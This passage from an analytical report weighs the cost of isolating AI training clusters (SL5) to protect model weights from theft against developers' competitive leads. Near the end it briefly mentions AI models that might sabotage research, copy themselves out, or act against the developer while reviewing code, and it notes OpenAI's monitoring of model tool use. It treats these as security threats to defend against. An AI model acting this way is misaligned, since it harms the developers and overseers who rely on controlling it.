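Anthropic's effort in the spring is better evidence of what a developer will give up to prevent theft. It began before the incidents became public, and Anthropic gave the danger from well-resourced attackers as one of its reasons. But when Anthropic had to choose where to put its resources in May, it chose to make improvements across its existing systems rather than study isolated networks, on the grounds that the improvements would make it safer sooner.

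OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to a lasting burden. Since August, OpenAI has required automatic monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI therefore needs people available at all hours and has accepted that a false alarm may stop a run.

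The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it checks, though this varies widely. If that inference made up half of a training run's computing, monitoring would add 10 percent to the total, and a cluster of fixed size would work about 9 percent more slowly. This loss is larger than most of the earlier debugging estimates that assumed 3 hours of review per failure. However, OpenAI can reduce it by buying more chips, which would not shorten an engineer's wait for permission to run new code.

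## Arguments about whether developers will adopt isolation

The controls that Anthropic and OpenAI had installed by the autumn of 2026 fall well short of an isolated training cluster, and people who work on AI security disagree about whether any developer will build one. Sceptics argue that isolation would slow a developer down without slowing its rivals. Supporters expect model weights to become so valuable that developers or governments will accept the slower pace.

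### The sceptical case

One former security practitioner predicted in an online discussion that nobody would ever adopt RAND's measures for SL5, because either the isolated network or the restrictions on suppliers would be enough to rule them out. The practitioner did not consider the measures unnecessary, but had seen organisations ask for high security, refuse the only measure that would provide it, and then install a much weaker substitute that they treated as equivalent. RAND's list for SL5 already seemed to show the start of this process, because it calls for strict limits on outside connections to a network that is supposed to have none.

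Nevo gives two economic reasons why companies invest too little in security. A company that invests heavily while its rivals do not will fall behind them, and it suffers only part of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model to use in a future war, for example, the weakness does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, also describes incentives as part of the problem.

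Spending on security is harder to justify when no theft is publicly known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because spies have no reason to announce a success and the victim may not notice. But a manager deciding whether to isolate a cluster knows that it will slow work down and doesn't know whether anyone would otherwise steal the weights.

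Anthropic's conduct in 2026 only partly fits the sceptical prediction. In May the company put general security improvements ahead of its study of isolated work, but it had a prototype by the end of September. The nuclear weapons laboratories show that some organisations accept air gaps, although they don't compete for customers or hire from the same international pool of engineers as AI developers.

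### The case for expecting adoption

The practitioner was answering a researcher who expected SL5 to become necessary once AI makes AI research ten times faster. Under SL5, even one of China's highest-priority operations should have only a 10 to 20 percent chance of stealing the weights within two years. Soon after that speedup, the researcher expected, developers would also need similar protection for their algorithms and against intruders who use the models on the developer's own computers. The researcher did not think developers were on course to achieve this and expected a rushed effort.

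Supporters of SL5 acknowledge that it would be a burden. One expected the burden to be large, especially if a developer introduced SL5 in a hurry, but thought that sales to customers would matter much less by then. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar assumption in the SL5 draft. They have in mind mainly a developer that is close to fully automating its research and gains more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Such a developer could make its service less convenient for customers without losing its main source of value.

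The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, and does not ask them to isolate their clusters now. This makes preparation easier to accept, but it leaves open whether any of them would switch.

The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and the former head of security at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the draft. The list shows that senior security staff thought the work worth their time, but they do not decide alone how much research speed a company gives up.

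Timing is another problem for supporters. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks that without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### The missing figure for an acceptable slowdown

No published survey, interview study or official statement appears to report how large a slowdown developers would accept. The closest figure is in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on protecting AI developers from foreign espionage. It gives a 10 percent slowdown as an example of what could hurt a single company against its competitors. The essay does not present this as a measurement or as a limit any company has stated.

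Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Respondents leaned towards caution when balancing speed against safety in AI development, and a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. But this general preference does not establish how many months of delay they would accept, and AI companies may weigh speed and safety differently.

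### Comparing a slowdown with a lead

Even without such a figure, a developer can compare the time it would lose with its lead over rivals:

time needed = normal time ÷ (1 − slowdown)

A developer working 10 percent slower takes 13.3 months (12 ÷ 0.9) to do 12 months of work. A rival that keeps its normal speed gains 1.3 months over that period.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, put the American lead over China in AI capabilities at about eight months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports tests of hacking ability in which the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap between two leading American developers may be smaller. The table uses an assumed gap of three months, and its last column covers the case in which only a final three-month training run takes place in isolation.

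| Slowdown | Time for 12 months of work | What remains of an 8-month lead | What remains of a 3-month lead | Delay if only the final run is isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 months | 6.7 months | 1.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 5 months | None | 0.8 months |
| 30% | 17.1 months | 2.9 months | None, and 2.1 months behind | 1.3 months |

A slowdown of only about 8 percent would erase a developer's one-month lead over a year's work. Delays accumulate, so a developer with an eight-month lead would keep some of it after a year's work if the slowdown were below 40 percent, but after two years' work only if it were below 25 percent. For a three-month lead, the limit falls from 20 to 11 percent.

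Developers would find a small slowdown much easier to accept, such as the 3.5 percent in the higher debugging estimate for a run like Llama 3 405B. But that estimate covers only the waits for new code during failures, not slower experiments, restricted offices or the difficulty of hiring people willing to work in them.

### Weighing the delay against theft

Isolation costs a developer part of its lead, and theft could cost it all of it. Suppose a thief who copies the weights catches up completely, and isolation prevents every theft. On average, the developer then keeps more of its lead by isolating if:

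chance of theft during the work > months lost ÷ months of lead

With an eight-month lead, the chance of theft would have to exceed 17 percent to justify a 10 percent slowdown, 38 percent for a 20 percent slowdown and 64 percent for a 30 percent slowdown.

Nobody knows the actual chance of theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as an open research question. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. If we assume this means an 80 percent chance over five years, the chance in any one year would be about 28 percent. That would justify a slowdown of 10 percent but not one of 20 percent. People who attend security workshops may be more worried about theft than other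 specialists.

Stealing a model might not give a thief the developer's whole lead. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers improve models mainly by using more computing power for each answer. Thieves would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay to run the model, which could be much more expensive. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so a Chinese thief might be able to run far fewer copies than a US developer.

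On the other hand, a model that can do AI research would help a thief build the next one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. IFP thinks that, in the best case, policies such as tighter controls on chip exports could extend the American lead to more than two years. With a two-year lead, a 6 percent chance of theft would be enough to justify a 10 percent slowdown, and a 13 percent chance would be enough to justify a 20 percent slowdown. A longer lead makes a slowdown easier to justify because the same delay uses up a smaller part of the lead and there is more to steal.

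The calculation is also sensitive to how well isolation works. Situational Awareness cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, if it made this its highest priority. Reducing the chance to single digits would take something close to a government project. Suppose the chance of theft is 30 percent without isolation, the lead is eight months and the slowdown is 10 percent:

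- Without isolation, the developer keeps an average lead of 5.6 months.
- If private isolation cuts the chance of theft to 20 percent, the average lead is 5.3 months, so the developer is slightly worse off.
- If isolation with government help cuts the chance to 5 percent, the average lead is 6.3 months.

A weak substitute of the kind the sceptical practitioner described could therefore lose the developer more than it saves. Losing months of lead is also only part of the harm from theft. Thieves could use a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, and much of the resulting damage would fall on other people. A government that counts this damage should be willing to accept a larger slowdown than a company that counts only its own losses.

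### What changes if rivals or governments take part

If all American developers isolate their clusters and slow down equally, none of them loses its place to another. A 10 percent slowdown would stretch a three-month lead to 3.3 months, because the follower would need longer to catch up. They would all still lose ground to developers abroad. Situational Awareness argues that the slowdown is worth it for the country, because progress at 90 percent of full speed is better than an advantage that spies immediately steal.

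If only the leading developer isolates, a foreign state can steal from the second-best one instead. Suppose the second developer is three months behind the leader and China is eight months behind. A theft from the second developer would leave China three months behind. If isolation also slows the leader by 10 percent over the next year's work, its lead over China falls to 1.7 months. Much of the national benefit therefore depends on protecting every developer near the front.

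A government requirement could solve this problem, but officials would have to decide which models it covered. In the SL5 draft, each developer sets the capability level at which a model needs protection, so a company under competitive pressure could postpone the burden by setting that level high. Isolation could also make it harder for other countries to see what a developer is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether this loss of visibility could make some security measures harmful.

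Nevo leaves open whether governments should require SL5, reward it or leave it to companies. IFP recommends that agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights at SL4 and SL5, in line with the federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It also wants the Department of War, intelligence agencies and research centres such as RAND to build a prototype cluster where companies could move very sensitive weights in an emergency. One of IFP's criteria is that its proposals should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Guidelines alone would fail this criterion if only cautious companies followed them.

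The prototype would be cheap compared with an isolated training cluster. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a larger data centre, both for inference. Nevo's full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. A company would avoid most of the construction cost but would have to do its most valuable work in a building it did not control.

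Government money could reduce the slowdown but not remove every wait. Thiergart suggested rewarding secure developers with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. An exemption might save time as well as money. If it allowed a developer to open a new cluster three months earlier, that would offset the time lost on a year's work at a 20 percent slowdown. But this gain would come only once, while the slowdown would continue every year.

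The delay also depends on how much of the work the developer isolates. At a 30 percent slowdown, isolating only the three-month final run causes about the same delay as slowing a whole year's work by 10 percent. However, the earlier experiments and some of the algorithms would stay in a less secure environment. Isolating only the finished model does not slow training, but thieves can still copy checkpoints during the run.

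### How automated research changes the balance

Automation could make isolation easier because fewer people would need access. Dean forecasts that the number of employees at the leading American developer with access to its most important recent secrets will fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to about 100 by the end of 2027, as AI takes over more of the research. A developer could screen and accommodate 100 people much more easily than 2,000. AI researchers inside the network could also write replacements for outside tools and explain unfamiliar error messages to engineers who cannot search the web.

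It also makes customers less important, whose traffic is hard to fit under an outbound cap. According to IFP, leading AI companies already use more computing power to develop new models than to serve existing ones to the public.

As research gets faster, a fixed approval delay slows it by a larger percentage. Suppose an isolated developer's experiment takes ten days of work and one day of waiting for approval. The wait lowers the speed of research by 9 percent. If AI systems do the same work in one day and approval still takes a day, the wait lowers it by 50 percent. To keep the reduction at 9 percent, the developer would have to cut the approval time to about two and a half hours. With a one-day wait, the developer would still finish in two days instead of eleven, but a rival with equally good AI and no isolation would need only one.

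The amount of code to review would grow too. If 100 researchers each submit one program a day and a person spends an hour reviewing each program, the developer needs about 13 reviewers working eight-hour days. Ten times as many programs would require 125 reviewers. The SL5 draft avoids much of this work by letting AI-written experiments run outside the Weight Enclaves, but experiments that need direct access to the weights would still require approval.

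AI could review most of these programs. If it approved 95 percent of the 1,000 daily submissions without human help, six or seven people could review the rest. But attackers can write code intended to deceive an AI reviewer, and the reviewer might be working against the developer. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a form of insider threat. That risk is another reason to isolate a model, but also a reason not to let a similar model control what enters the protected network.

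How much progress a one-week stop loses depends on what "ten times faster" means. If AI progress becomes ten times faster, the stop loses what used to be ten weeks of progress. If AI only does ten times as much research labour, progress may speed up much less, because the available chips still limit the number of experiments. A delay would then lose less progress, but stolen weights would also give a thief less of an advantage, so SL5 would be less urgent.

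Automation therefore strengthens the case for protecting the weights, but it does not ensure that the slowdown from isolation stays acceptable. To keep it acceptable, a developer would probably have to automate its security reviews about as quickly as it automates its research.

### Adopting isolation in stages

A developer can start with the measures that disturb research least. The first is a cap on outbound traffic from the existing cluster, such as the limit Anthropic announced in May 2025. Researchers can keep running new code under a cap. In April 2025, Dean expected companies to restrict fast outgoing connections in 2026 as a central step towards protecting weights at SL3.

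The next step would be to isolate stored weights and some internal inference, so that staff could learn to bring in updates and repair machines without an outside connection. Isolated training would come last because it needs the most computing power and the fastest code reviews.

Staff can prepare for each stage before it begins. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post with advice for heads of security, proposes recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a replacement for each. The company could download Wikipedia, for example, and buy some employees a separate computer for social media. Engineers could try a safer way to access the weights, report what slows them down, and return to the old way while the security team improves the new one.

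Starting early leaves room for compromises. The developer who spent six years on an air-gapped military network gave working from home as an example. A company that starts early could allow it for a while and test whether employees would accept a secure office near their homes, while one that starts in an emergency would probably ban it. Situational Awareness also argues that introducing strict measures gradually would slow research less than imposing them all at once during an arms race.

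But a developer cannot put off all the work on isolated training until the earlier stages are complete. Suitable buildings and chips have long lead times, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also stresses, so the developer would have to order them while researchers were still using the connected cluster. If it then never switched to isolated training, it would have paid for some features that it did not need.

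The task force's six-month target assumes that this preparation is complete, and the switch would take longer without it. In Dean's scenario, moving from SL3 to SL5 protection for weights takes about 12 months even with top-priority government support. The workshop participants also leaned towards thinking that six months with that much support would not be enough to reach SL5.

Even if the isolated cluster took only six months to prepare, a developer that stopped training in the meantime would have two months left of an eight-month lead. If it kept training on the connected cluster and the chance of theft was 30 percent a year, it would face a 16 percent chance of having its weights stolen before the switch. It could shorten this period by testing the isolated cluster on less valuable models first. It would also have to decide in advance which capability would trigger the move, because managers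 under competitive pressure might otherwise keep postponing it.
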